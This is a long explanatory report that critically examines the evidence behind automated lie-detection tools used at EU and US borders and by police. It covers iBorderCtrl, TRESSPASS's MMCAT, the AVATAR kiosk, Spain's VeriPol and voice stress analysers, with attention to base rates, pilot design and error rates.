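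Small tests cannot show whether a system works equally well for different groups. iBorderCtrl's test runs on unseen participants included nine truthful people, only one of whom was a woman. The software was right about her 38% of the time, compared with an average of about 80% for the eight men. One person is too few to show that the system treats women worse, but the test gives no reason to think it treats them equally well. A researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch worried that VeriPol might pick up on words or sentence structures more common among people of a certain age, class or ethnic background.

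### If a flag only leads to a second check

Defenders of these systems reply that officers use a flag only to decide whom to check, and then find out the truth themselves. This is a good argument when officers have time to check only some people. In the border example, they would find one liar for every 34 flagged travellers they checked, compared with one for every 100 travellers chosen at random.

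But the second check takes up officers' and travellers' time. Suppose it takes 15 minutes and always gives the right answer. Checking all 25,500 flagged travellers would take 6,375 officer hours, the work of about four full-time officers for a year, or 8.5 hours for each liar found. The initial assessment of all 100,000 travellers, at 20 seconds each, would take only about 556 hours. Truthful travellers would spend nearly 6,200 hours being questioned, not counting time spent in line. On a coach with 50 passengers, the test would flag about 13, and one officer would need more than three hours to check them.

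For robbery reports, the time required is much more reasonable. If 5% of reports are false and each follow-up interview takes an hour, police would spend about three hours per false report found. The greater harm is to the victims, because two-thirds of those interviews would be with someone who had really been robbed and was now suspected of a crime.

A second check can also be wrong. If it had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its mistakes were unrelated to the software's, 675 liars and 2,475 truthful travellers would fail both checks. Only 21% of the people who failed twice would be lying. The real figure could be lower, because someone whose nervousness misleads the software may also seem suspicious to an officer, especially one who has already seen the flag.

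Much depends on whether the second check can settle the question. Opening a suitcase shows what is in it, but no comparable search can prove that someone is not a spy or does not intend to overstay a visa. The National Research Council cites an official review that found the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, with the officers concerned in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

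### What a credible field test would report

Loconte and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before they test a finished model on new data. For a system that will judge travellers, complainants or job applicants, a credible report would include at least the following:

- The design, including when the developers fixed the model and threshold, what questions people answered, what was at stake for them, and how the analysis treated inconclusive results.
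- The sample, counted in people, with an explanation of how the researchers chose them and confidence intervals for both kinds of error. To support a false positive rate below 1%, a test would need about 300 truthful people and no false positives. If 1% of travellers lie, researchers would need to screen about 10,000 to include 100 liars.
- The ground truth, including how the researchers established who had lied and how many cases they could not resolve. They would also have to investigate a random sample of the people the system cleared, because otherwise they could not tell how many liars it missed.
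- The base rate among the people screened, with its uncertainty, and the resulting positive predictive value. If the base rate is unknown, the report should give results for a plausible range.
- Sensitivity and specificity for each relevant group, such as by sex, age, ethnicity, language and disability, with the number of people in each.
- The name of an evaluator who has no financial stake in the system, has access to the raw results and is free to publish them even if they are unfavourable.

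## What happened when lie detectors were tried at borders?

The EU has funded two research projects that brought automated lie detection, or something close to it, to border crossings. iBorderCtrl interviewed people online and scored their honesty from their faces. TRESSPASS gave border guards a tool that tracked the behaviour of the person they were questioning. Neither project has published an error rate from its border trials, and there is no public evidence that any border authority now uses such a system for routine checks.

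### The plan for iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl, short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System, ran from September 2016 to August 2019. The EU paid its entire budget of €4,501,877.50, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. The 13 partners included police and border forces from Hungary, Poland and Latvia, several technology companies, and Manchester Metropolitan University, whose researchers supplied the lie detector. The project was aimed at people from outside the EU who enter it by land.

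A traveller would first enter personal details at home and upload documents such as a passport, a visa and a hotel booking. An on-screen avatar of a uniformed border guard would ask questions while a webcam filmed the answers. The traveller would then receive a QR code to show at the border.

The lie detector was a version of Silent Talker, the face-reading system described earlier. It located the face and eyes in each video frame and followed 38 channels of movement, such as an eye going from open to half closed. It scored each second of video from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive) and averaged the scores over each answer. An average of −0.05 or lower counted as truthful, +0.05 or higher as deceptive, and anything in between as unknown. Both cutoffs are very close to zero, so an average only slightly above or below it was enough for a verdict.

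O'Shea and colleagues, who developed the detector, wanted the avatar to change its attitude from question to question according to these scores. Another project publication, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, describes an avatar that acts "rather sceptical" when an answer seems wrong. That might unsettle a liar, but it might equally unsettle an honest traveller whom the software had misread on the first question, making them show more of the behaviour that the software treats as suspicious.

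A separate risk tool would combine the interview result with document checks and other data, possibly including the Twitter posts of travellers who consented. Low-risk travellers would get a short check at the border and higher-risk travellers a longer one. The guard would scan the QR code, take fingerprints, scan the veins of the palm and compare the traveller's face with earlier images. The software would then recalculate the risk, and the guard would decide.

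The developers argue for this arrangement on the grounds that a few minutes of questioning at home takes no time at the crossing, where time is scarce. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's summary in the EU's CORDIS research database, adds that automation would reduce guards' workload and their "subjective errors". Whether the system would save time overall depends on how many honest travellers the software flags, because each of them needs a longer check.

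### The study behind the 75% figure

Published accounts disagree on whether the developers' 2018 study had 30 participants or 32. The study's data table lists 32, of whom 17 lied and 15 told the truth. The abstract gives the number as 30, possibly because O'Shea and colleagues held back one liar and one truth teller for each test on unseen people and trained the software on the other 30.

All participants packed a suitcase with clothes, toiletries and a boxed bottle of perfume. The truth tellers then answered questions under their own names and talked about a real friend or relative. The liars received a false identity, a short life story and an invented relative, and someone working with the researchers put a prohibited item in the perfume box. Some liars carried a test tube that supposedly held an infectious disease, and some of them also watched a video about turning it into a weapon.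 Others carried forbidden seeds or soap powder that stood in for drugs.

These versions were supposed to vary how much was at stake. O'Shea and colleagues did not report results for each version, though comparing them might have shown whether more serious lies are easier to detect.

The interview had 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" and "Where were you born?" Police and border forces had supplied real questions, but many made no sense in a laboratory, so the researchers wrote substitutes. The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a hidden human operator decided when to move on, so the study did not test an avatar that reacts to the interviewee.

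When tested on people who were not in its training data, the software was right on average 75.55% of the time about truth tellers and 73.66% of the time about liars, so "about 75%" is a fair summary.

The staged lies raise a further doubt, because the liars had to remember a name, birth date and birthplace they had only just learned. A real smuggler travelling on a genuine passport does not have to do this, so the software may partly have learned what people look like when they recall a briefing. Seven of the 17 liars were women, compared with three of the 15 truth tellers, so software that picked up on differences between men's and women's faces would also have gained a small advantage. And 22 of the 32 participants were white Europeans, although the system was meant for people from outside the EU.

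O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that their data was too limited and their groups unbalanced. They expected more participants to improve accuracy on new people. That is plausible, but no larger independent test has appeared. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the only scientific assessments of the technology come from the university that developed it. Breyer, a German civil liberties campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's documents. He also notes that the researchers patented the technology and sell it through a company, Silent Talker Ltd.

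Earlier evidence for Silent Talker comes from a 2006 study of 39 people. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, put its accuracy at 63% to 70%. O'Shea and colleagues cite the same study but give a range of 74% to 87%, "depending on the experimental condition", so the two ranges probably describe different tests. The EU relied on this one small staged experiment when it funded a border system.

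Minkin and Brandner argue that using software to advise border guards is justified only if it outperforms trained people. They say Silent Talker does not, because trained parole officers once scored 76.7%. The principle is sound, but that small study is a poor benchmark, as explained earlier, and Silent Talker's laboratory scores were higher than those of most professionals, which are near chance. The more important question is whether it would also outperform them at a border.

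### What the pilots measured

CORDIS reports "extensive piloting tests" in three countries and two phases, with Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers evaluating the system. It calls the results "very interesting and promising" but gives no figures. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not obtain the documents describing the pilots' scenarios and results.

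The most detailed public account of a test is therefore a news article, The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*. Its reporter took the avatar interview in 2019 before crossing from Serbia into Hungary, and answered all 16 questions honestly. The system classified four of her answers as false and scored her 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer told her the result called for further checks, but nobody carried them out. Travellers did not normally see the score, which appeared on the guard's tablet. The reporter got hers only by filing a request under European privacy law.

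One person's experience doesn't show how often the system was wrong, but this one is consistent with the laboratory results. If the software misjudged 25% of honest answers, and its mistakes were independent, an honest traveller who answered 16 questions would have four answers marked false on average. About 60% of honest travellers would have at least four, and only 1% would have none.

Accuracy for truthful people in the laboratory ranged from 38% to 100%, so in practice some honest travellers would pass easily and others would fail on many questions. The calculation still shows why thresholds need to be set carefully when risk levels depend on the number of "false" answers. The Intercept reports that iBorderCtrl assigned medium or high risk in this way, but does not say how many "false" answers each level required.

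The pilots could have supplied the missing numbers. Breyer says the EU's home affairs commissioner conceded, after two parliamentary questions, that the project had not evaluated what share of people the software classed as lying, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often for some groups than others. The last omission is particularly hard to excuse, because the developers had pointed out the imbalance in their sample, and Giovanni Buttarelli, then head of the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept he was concerned that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin.

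The share of volunteers flagged would have been useful even if the researchers didn't know who had lied. If nearly all the volunteers were honest and the software flagged a quarter of them, its false positive rate was about a quarter. To estimate how many liars the system missed, the researchers would have had to tell some volunteers to lie, as they had done in the laboratory.

It is unclear who took part in the trials. Commissioner Ylva Johansson told the European Parliament in March 2020 that they had involved "only staff members of the project" (*Parliamentary question*, 2020), but The Intercept's reporter was not a member of staff. The project may not have counted her interview as part of a trial, or the commissioner's information may have been incomplete. The unpublished pilot reports would presumably settle the matter.

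### Research, or a product in development?

The Commission's main defence is that iBorderCtrl was only a research project. Johansson wrote that it "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system", that lie detection was one component among several, and that any practical use would first require a careful assessment, including its effects on society. This is a reasonable defence of funding the research, because governments need to know whether a technology works before they accept or reject it, and an experiment with volunteers is a much better way to find out than an untested rollout.

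The project's website acknowledged that the technology would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but said that because the test was voluntary, "issues with respect to discrimination, human dignity, etc. therefore cannot occur". Consent may protect people from being forced to take part, but it does not stop the software from being less accurate for some groups. It would also mean much less to a traveller who had to choose between the interview and a slower crossing.

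Documents from the project are also hard to reconcile with the Commission's account. One technical report, which AlgorithmWatch obtained, states that industry partners were the main developers and wanted "to one day move beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market". They designed the system for quick deployment once the funding ended. A communications plan acknowledged that using the lie detector at borders would require a new legal basis, and proposed outreach to members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities "to foster such legal reforms". The Commission had blacked out these passages, and Breyer recovered them with technical help.

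iBorderCtrl spent part of its public funding on arguing for changes to the law that would allow its lie detector to be used, but according to Breyer, it did not find out how often the detector was wrong. Researchers can properly hope that their work will be used, and EU research programmes generally encourage this. But a project that seeks to change the law so that its product can be used has all the more reason to measure the product's errors.

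In a 2019 statement quoted by Breyer, the Commission said that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed the scientific assumptions, "including the statistical significance" of the lie detector. The EU has not released that evaluation. Even if the results were statistically significant, that would mean only that the software probably does better than chance, and a detector can do better than chance while still being wrong about a quarter of honest travellers.

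### TRESSPASS and its interview tool

*EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reported that the Commission was funding a follow-up project with €8 million. Breyer calls TRESSPASS, which ran from 2018 to 2021, iBorderCtrl's successor, but this is only partly right. The TRESSPASS partners wrote their proposal in 2017, when iBorderCtrl had barely started, though they later used whatever iBorderCtrl results they could get.

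TRESSPASS studied "risk-based" border control, in which guards use information about travellers to decide whom to check closely. One of its 17 components was the Multi-Modal Communication Analysis Tool (MMCAT), built by the Dutch research organisation TNO and the company VicarVision. A camera and microphone recorded the person being interviewed. The software picked out head movements, upper-body posture and small facial expressions, and suggested mental processes, such as emotions, that might explain them. A trained guard ran the interview and drew the conclusions.

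In *Technologische ondersteuning van interviews in TRESSPASS*, an explanation published in 2026 after questions from journalists, TNO rejects the name "lie detector" for the tool, MMCAT. TNO argues that MMCAT registered behaviour but did not itself detect lies, and that it could at most contribute a little to an interview that rested mainly on what the person said. The explanation also compares MMCAT to a polygraph that does not touch the body.

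Investico's *Verantwoording onderzoek AI aan de Europese buitengrens* reports that two lie-detection researchers, Bruno Verschuere of the University of Amsterdam and Bennett Kleinberg of Tilburg University, disagreed when journalists described MMCAT to them. Verschuere defines a lie detector as a test that uses a signal, technique or measurement to tell truth from lies, and he considers MMCAT a clear example.

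TNO is right that MMCAT, unlike iBorderCtrl, left the final inference to a person. But by TNO's own account, the developers chose which behaviours to track partly through a card-game experiment in which they looked for the best indicators of lying. Whatever the tool is called, a guard who sees those behaviours highlighted on a screen is getting evidence about honesty.

TNO also makes a stronger argument, that a guard deciding whether to hold someone for longer can use weaker evidence than a court, which needs near certainty. TRESSPASS would have used the tool only on travellers whom earlier screening had marked as a serious risk. If that screening worked, liars would be much more common in the interview room than in the passport queue, and a larger share of the tool's flags would be correct. In the earlier example, raising the share of liars from 1% to 10% raised the share of correct flags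 from 3% to 25%, which still left three out of four flags wrong.

TNO's reply to sceptical scientists is less convincing, because its objection also applies to MMCAT. TNO says that studies of nonverbal behaviour often ignore the need for a personal baseline, a record of how a particular person normally behaves. But it also says that MMCAT's developers made no personal baseline when they chose the behaviours to track, and that TRESSPASS did no research on how to use one at the scale of border control.

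#### What the guards thought of it

TRESSPASS held pilots in the Netherlands, on Poland's border with Belarus and at the Greek port of Piraeus. The Dutch pilot dealt only with irregular migration, a threat TNO considered too minor to justify the tool, so only the Polish and Greek pilots used it. All interviewees were consenting volunteers, and TNO states that no real traveller received a risk score.

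TRESSPASS's *D8.5 Lessons Learnt from Pilots* (2021) reports that border guards found the tool useful and liked the idea of technical support in interviews. Guards in the Greek pilot, who used a version with an improved display, rated the display more highly than guards in Poland did. They suggested that novices would benefit more than experienced colleagues.

These answers show that guards might accept such a tool, but not that it works. TNO says the project used MMCAT only to study how guards perceived the technology, and that the tool had to seem credible to them for this purpose. A guard's favourable impression is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially as nobody had told the guard how often the tool was right. TRESSPASS stated in its published FAQ that the pilots did not validate effectiveness at real border crossings.

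TNO says EU security rules restrict what the partners may publish about the tool's specific behavioural indicators and its performance, because the information could help people evade it. This concern is legitimate when a detector relies on behaviour that people can learn to control. But the restrictions also prevent the travellers and scientists with the most reason to question the tool from examining it.

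One guard's misunderstanding of the tool deserves more attention than the pilots' approval ratings. All the guards were told in training that the tool offered support and did not make decisions, but after trying it, this guard still expected it to give a clearer verdict. The staff explained its purpose again, and the TRESSPASS report treats the episode as a warning about future misuse.

The project itself rated the clarity of MMCAT's required functions as "low", the only one of nine assessed components to receive that grade, and recommended another round of design and testing. The partners suggested that the EU consider export controls on technology that observes and records interviews, although they judged MMCAT too immature to need them. TNO says nobody developed the tool further after the project ended.

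### AVATAR, the American kiosk

Researchers at the University of Arizona developed the best-known American system, AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time). A traveller stands at a kiosk and answers an on-screen agent's questions while sensors record signals such as the voice and eye movements. O'Shea and colleagues cited experiments from the same research group that culminated in an attempt to smuggle a concealed bomb past an avatar. They took these as a sign that an avatar can draw out cues to deception, but called the evidence for using one at borders limited. They also noted that such systems tend to measure arousal, through the voice or the skin, and use it as a proxy for lying.

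Aaron Elkins, one of the developers of the AVATAR kiosk, said in 2018 that it was right 60% to 75% of the time, and occasionally up to 80%. By then, US Customs and Border Protection had tried it at Nogales, Arizona, on applicants to a programme that gives trusted travellers faster crossings, and Frontex, the EU's border agency, had supported a trial at Bucharest airport.

A field trial with real applicants can show whether people understand the kiosk, how long an interview takes and whether the sensors work in a busy building. It can measure accuracy only if someone independently finds out which applicants lied. That is especially difficult with people who volunteer for a background check, since few are likely to have much to hide. The accuracy claims therefore depend on experiments with staged lies and are no better than the figures for Silent Talker. Neither agency is publicly known to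 have adopted the kiosk for routine checks.

### Does any border use a lie detector now?

Reports that the EU is about to introduce lie detectors keep appearing, often in connection with two new entry systems. The Entry/Exit System (EES) records the fingerprints, facial images and border crossings of visitors from outside the EU. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) requires visitors who do not need a visa to apply online for permission to travel. In 2024, Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector* discussed iBorderCtrl alongside both systems.

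The connection has some basis. According to CORDIS, iBorderCtrl "already implements many of the features planned" for EES and ETIAS. But the shared features are things like registration before travel, as with the ETIAS form, and biometric checks, such as the fingerprints taken for EES. The laws that set up EES and ETIAS do not provide for an interview with an avatar or for any analysis of a traveller's honesty from their face.

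A similar claim surfaced in August 2026, when *EU‑funded lie‑detectors for migrants make their debut* (Bonini, 2026) reported on a parliamentary question about a tool that TNO and VicarVision had built. The tool was MMCAT, which nobody had worked on for about five years, although the headline suggests that border guards had a new device. The question attributed the funding to Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, but MMCAT dates from the previous programme. TNO knows of no Horizon Europe project that has continued the work.

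The EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, denied in his answer that the Commission had ever paid for projects "specifically developing 'lie detectors'" to be used at borders. His denial depends largely on the word "specifically". Lie detection was not the sole purpose of iBorderCtrl, but EU money did pay for a component called the Automatic Deception Detection System, which its developers tested in a simulated border interview. Brunner also said that the research had helped the EU better understand how reliable such technologies are. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that two projects published no error rates from their pilots.

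The available evidence on current use, though, is consistent with his statement. Minkin and Brandner wrote in early 2024 that it was not known whether iBorderCtrl would ever be deployed, and no border authority has since announced that it uses the system. Undisclosed trials cannot be ruled out, given the secrecy around the pilots, but routine use would be harder to hide because travellers would have to sit through the interview.

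## What happened when police used lie-detection software?

Spain's National Police used VeriPol, its tool for spotting false robbery reports, from October 2018 to October 2024. Police in the United States have used voice stress analysis, commercial software that looks for signs of deception in the voice, for longer. The evidence for both is poor. Nobody has published a proper test of VeriPol's accuracy since its launch, and when researchers checked voice stress analysis against urine tests, it missed most of the lies.

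VeriPol grew out of the frustration of Miguel Camacho Collados, a police inspector and mathematician who saw colleagues in Granada "wasting a lot of time investigating cases that had never occurred", according to Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police*. Some people invent a robbery to claim insurance, and others to avoid telling their family that they lost something valuable. Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados add in *Applications of Data Science in Policing* that most of these complainants are respected citizens whom police must presume innocent, so officers who suspect a lie have to be careful. A tool that flagged doubtful reports early would free detectives to work on real robberies.

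### How VeriPol scored a report

An officer pressed a button in the police's report system, and VeriPol returned a probability that the report was false. To do this, it first put the text in lower case, reduced each word to its dictionary form and dropped common words such as articles. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, who developed it, also deleted the names of provinces and regions. Some police departments exposed far more false reports than others, which experts attributed to the officers' skill and priorities rather than the honesty of local people. With the place names left in, the software might have rated a report as more likely to be false because it mentioned an area where police exposed more false reports.

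VeriPol then counted the sentences in the text, the occurrences of each word, and grammatical types such as pronouns and negations. It turned each count into several features: the raw count, its logarithm, its share of the total, and whether the item appeared at all.

This produces a very large number of features, and a rare word that occurred only in false reports by chance would seem to identify them perfectly. The developers therefore dropped words found in 1% of reports or fewer, along with words found in nearly all of them. They chose among the rest with LASSO, a statistical method that sets the weights of less useful features to zero.

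The last step was logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

probability of falsehood = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*s*), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. A positive weight raises the estimated probability that a report is false. If nothing else changed, the appearance of the word "day", with a weight of 0.48, would raise that probability from 50% to 62%, while "bus", at −0.52, would lower it from 50% to 37%. Some weights are much larger, such as 25.6 for "iPhone", but only because they multiply a very small share, so they cannot be compared with the weights for a word's appearance.

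| Part of the story | Words that suggest a false report | Words that suggest a true report |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | back, behind, helmet, shove | grab, wrestle, shout, landing |
| The property | iPhone, backpack, handbag, cash | pendant, chain |
| The description | only, black, negations | beard, hair, thin, number plate |
| Other details | insurance, policy, lawyer, contract | police, doctor, friend, neighbour |

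False reports tended to be shorter than true ones and to focus on the property rather than the attacker and the struggle. One sign of a false report was the word "disregard", which comes from a standard legal warning printed in every report. The word makes up a larger share of a shorter text, so it was in effect a measure of length.

Most of this is sensible, and it fits the theory that invented accounts contain less detail. But some victims of real robberies also have little detail to give. If a robber in a motorcycle helmet shoves someone from behind and takes their iPhone, the victim won't have seen a face and will give almost exactly the kind of account that VeriPol associated with lying.

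The developers' explanations of the words also need checking. They list "Grand", from the Samsung Galaxy Grand phone, as a sign of a false report, although in their model it counted towards a true one. To their credit, they published the weights, so outsiders can find such problems. They acknowledge that the same analysis shows people how to get away with a false report.

### Where the 91% came from

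VeriPol's developers trained and tested it on the same 534 true and 588 false reports, all from 2015. An officer with long interrogation experience spent two years labelling them. Scientific American reports that all the cases were closed, meaning a court had convicted the thief or the complainant had confessed to making up the story.

These labels are much better than those in most laboratory studies, and the lies were real ones told to police officers. However, the false reports included only those that police had already exposed. Lies good enough to fool an experienced officer would have been missing from the false examples, so VeriPol had little chance to learn to detect them.

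The developers got their accuracy figure of 91.5% by training the software on all the reports but one, testing it on the one left out and repeating this for every report. It is unclear from their description whether they also selected the words again each time. If they selected them only once, using all 1,122 reports, then 91.5% is too high, because each test report had already helped to shape the model. They also did not test the model on reports from a later year, when thieves might be taking different things.

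Two police experts classified 659 of the same reports, working only from the text. They were right 76% and 73% of the time, compared with 93% for VeriPol on that sample. The gap was widest for true reports. VeriPol correctly identified 89% of them, while one expert identified 63% and the other 39%.

This is the best evidence in VeriPol's favour, because it suggests software could protect some victims from unfounded suspicion. But the comparison was not quite fair, because VeriPol had been trained on hundreds of labelled reports of the same kind, and the officers could not question the complainant as they normally would.

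### The pilot, and why a confession is weak proof

In June 2017 the developers tried VeriPol for a week in Murcia and then for a week in Málaga, at ten police departments in all. Two officers who specialised in false reports went to each city, installed the software, trained local colleagues and supervised the work. They ran VeriPol on every new robbery report and every robbery case still open from 2017.

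Police closed 31 cases as false in Murcia and 49 in Málaga, compared with averages of about 3 and 12 for the whole month of June over the previous nine years. This pilot produced the 83.54% confession rate mentioned earlier. All 21 officers who answered a survey afterwards thought VeriPol could be useful in robbery investigations.

The jump in closed cases is hard to credit to the software alone. The earlier averages come from ordinary months, when there were no visiting specialists and no search through five months of open cases. Officers who reread a backlog that size and called in everyone they doubted would probably have closed more cases than usual even without the software.

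The published numbers are also inconsistent. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues give the closed cases as 31 and 49 in one place and as 25 and 39 in another, and Scientific American repeated the lower pair. Their confession rate for Málaga, 84.78%, fits 39 confessions from 46 people, but 49 confessions can't give that rate for any whole number of people. The rate is above 80% on any reading, but the number of people it is based on is uncertain.

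A more serious problem is the use of confessions to show that VeriPol was right. As with the polygraph, the test influenced who confessed, because officers questioned people the software had flagged and any confession then counted as proof that the flag was correct. Officers had no comparable reason to question people the software had cleared, so the lies it missed were not counted.

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues reasonably reply that the true share of correct flags should have been at least 83.54%, because police closed a case as false only if the complainant confessed, and some liars presumably never did.

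That would follow if every confession was true and officers questioned everyone whom VeriPol flagged. The second condition cannot be checked, because the developers did not report how many people it flagged. Most of the confessions were probably true, since admitting to inventing a robbery means admitting to a crime. But a real victim who finds that the police no longer believe them might also take back the report to end the interview, and this would have counted as a correct flag in the pilot.

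The pilot also had no comparison group. If experienced interviewers without any software get confessions from 80% of the people they suspect, VeriPol added very little. A better trial would have had officers question a random mix of flagged and unflagged complainants without knowing who had been flagged, and then look for outside evidence of who had lied.

Interviewing seems to have mattered a great deal. Police gave VeriPol training to 670 officers, and later told researchers that it covered how to interview a complainant whose report looked false, not how to use the software, which only required pressing a button. The training also reminded officers to be polite because the person might be innocent.

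### Whose words did VeriPol read?

Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough outside assessment in *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*. They are legal scholars, statisticians and mathematicians at two universities in Valencia, and a human rights organisation commissioned and partly funded their work. Their evidence was limited to one meeting at police headquarters, some figures sent by email and the views of three officers.

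Their main objection is that VeriPol analyzed an officer's written account of what the complainant said, not the complainant's own words. "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says," one officer told AlgorithmWatch. AlgorithmWatch also found that part of the training taught officers to write in a way the software could process.

An officer who doubts a complainant may ask fewer questions and write a shorter, vaguer report. VeriPol rates short, vague reports as more likely to be false, so its result could reflect the officer's own suspicion but look like independent evidence. Officers also wrote the reports used to train VeriPol, so it was at least applied to the kind of text it was trained on, but that would not help a complainant whose officer wrote carelessly.

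Police told the Valencia researchers that they knew about this problem and that it was one reason VeriPol's result was never decisive. They also said that officers translated statements made in other languages into Spanish before running the software. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, the Spanish edition of the assessment, Martínez Garay (2025) warns that such a tool could disadvantage people who speak Spanish less well or use a different regional variety. Nobody outside the police had the data to check whether VeriPol did.

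The Valencia team also questioned the belief that more than half of Spain's robbery reports are false. Between 2014 and 2022, police classed only 2.4% to 5% of violent robbery reports as false each year. The team argues that either false reports are rare or VeriPol does not catch over 90% of them. This argument is not conclusive, because officers ran the software on only some reports and did not have to act on a flag. Many lies could have gone undetected even if the software was accurate.

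### Why police stopped using it

VeriPol reached about 240 police stations, and by October 2020 officers had used it on roughly 84,000 reports. In 2019 they ran it on 49,702 reports, of which 2,338 led to a case for inventing a crime. In 2022 they had run it on only 3,762 reports by October.

Police also found 511 false violent robbery reports in 2022, four years after VeriPol's launch. Civio describes these as part of the 3,762, but police told the Valencia researchers that the figure covered all false reports detected that year by any means, and that they could not tell how many involved VeriPol.

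Use was voluntary, and officers had no written instructions on when to run the software or what to do with a high score. The Valencia team learned the views of three officers, two of whom considered it unreliable. La Voz de Galicia reported in 2020 that the station in Vigo had gone two years without using it because nobody had installed it or trained the staff.

The software was also becoming outdated. Its creators had given it to the police for free but wanted payment to monitor and update it, and the contract was still pending in late 2022. Apart from about a thousand reports added in the first year, VeriPol's data still reflected the language and stolen goods of 2015. Police told the researchers that they did not want to encourage its use until someone had updated it. This was a reasonable precaution, but suspending the software until someone had tested it would have been better.

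The National Police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The interior ministry told Civio that this was because the tool's results were not valid in court proceedings. That is a strange reason to drop it, since its stated purpose was to help detectives decide which cases to look at and it was never supposed to provide evidence for a trial. The decision came about a month after the Valencia report and three months after the EU AI Act was published, but the ministry has not said that either influenced it.

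### Voice stress analysis in an Oklahoma jail

The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) are two of the best-known products for detecting stress in the voice. Training and equipment for CVSA cost a police department $11,500 on average, and LVA could cost up to $20,000, according to *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm.

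In earlier laboratory tests, CVSA had been around 50% accurate. Its supporters objected that the stakes in these tests were too low, so the institute paid for a study in a jail. Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues carried out the study in Oklahoma County in early 2006 and reported it in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (2007).

Interviewers questioned 319 men soon after their arrest, using CVSA for the first 12 days and LVA for the next 12. They asked whether each man had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours. Each man then gave a urine sample. The interviewers had taken the manufacturers' six-day training courses, and representatives of both companies had approved the questions and the format.

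This design avoids the problem with VeriPol's pilot, because a urine test does not depend on the software's result or on how hard anyone pressed for a confession. Errors are still possible, because the laboratory did not confirm positive screening results with a more precise test, and a man might misremember when he last smoked marijuana.

On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers. LVA caught 21% of lies and CVSA 8%. Since very few men lied about some of the drugs, the pooled answers are a safer guide. The interviewers, reading the software's output, flagged 26 of 148 lies (18%) and 110 of 1,430 truthful answers (8%). That may be slightly better than chance, but they missed more than four-fifths of the lies, and about four-fifths of their flags were wrong.

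The manufacturers' own certified examiners did worse than the interviewers, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the poor results. The examiners were more likely to flag a truthful answer (147 of 1,047, or 14%) than a lie (10 of 104, or 10%). CVSA's examiner could not reach a decision on about half of the recordings.

Figures from this study can make the software look better or worse than it was. The interviewers classified about 85% of answers correctly, but calling every answer truthful would have been right 91% of the time. The National Institute of Justice's accuracy figure of about 50% takes both error rates into account and is much closer to the software's real value.

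Manufacturers could still object that the stakes were lower than in a real interrogation, because the researchers promised the men that their answers could not be used against them. But a later study of LVA, using real police questioning, was no more encouraging, according to Discover's *More Bad News For Voice "Lie Detection"*.

### Can deterrence justify a lie detector?

A lie detector that doesn't work might still make people more honest if they believe it works. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect. In the jail study, 14% of the men who tested positive for a drug had denied using any, compared with 40% in a 2003 survey done without the software at the same jail. The National Institute of Justice suggested that the mere presence of the software may have made the men more honest.

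The effect is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. Apart from the men themselves, the National Institute of Justice mentions only the software and the length of the interview as differences between the surveys. Damphousse and colleagues also report that the earlier interviews took place in a hallway and the later ones in a fairly private room. People may well be more candid about drugs when nobody is walking past. The share of marijuana users who lied fell from 33% to 11%, but the share of cocaine users who lied fell only from 52% to 46%.

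It is also unclear what the men believed about the program. According to the institute's summary, interviewers told them it would detect deceptive answers. But according to the full report, the interviewers said only that they were testing how well the software measured stress, although many of the men called it a lie detector.

VeriPol's developers hoped for the same effect nationwide. "People are going to think more than once before filing a fake report," Camacho Collados told Scientific American. Deterrence is appealing because it saves police time and avoids interrogations. In early 2019 a police commissioner announced that the share of reports found to be false had dropped by 40% in the first two months of the year and suggested that publicity about VeriPol might be the reason.

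The full figures do not support this. Before VeriPol's launch, police recorded 1,685 false reports of violent robbery in 2015 and 1,259 in 2017. They recorded 1,306 in 2018 and 1,212 in 2019, a fall of 7%. The number then halved in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. A legal change in 2015, and the Supreme Court's later interpretation of it, had also made it harder to prosecute people for inventing a robbery by an unknown attacker, so officers may have put less effort into exposing these false reports.

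Police and developers also took opposite results as evidence that VeriPol worked. In the pilot it was a rise in the number of false reports detected, and after the launch it was a fall. Both are weak evidence unless someone decides in advance which result would count as failure.

Deterrence also has drawbacks. It depends on the public overestimating the software, and the National Institute of Justice warned that the effect might fade as people learned how accurate the software was. Officers may overestimate it too. The institute noted reports of false confessions in investigations that used voice stress analysis. A warning that a computer will check every report could also discourage real victims from coming forward, particularly those who already expect the police to doubt them. Nobody appears to have measured whether VeriPol had this effect.

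### Which police forces use such tools now?

No Spanish police force is known to use VeriPol today. Only the National Police adopted it, and plans to extend it to the Civil Guard, Spain's other national force, were apparently never carried out.

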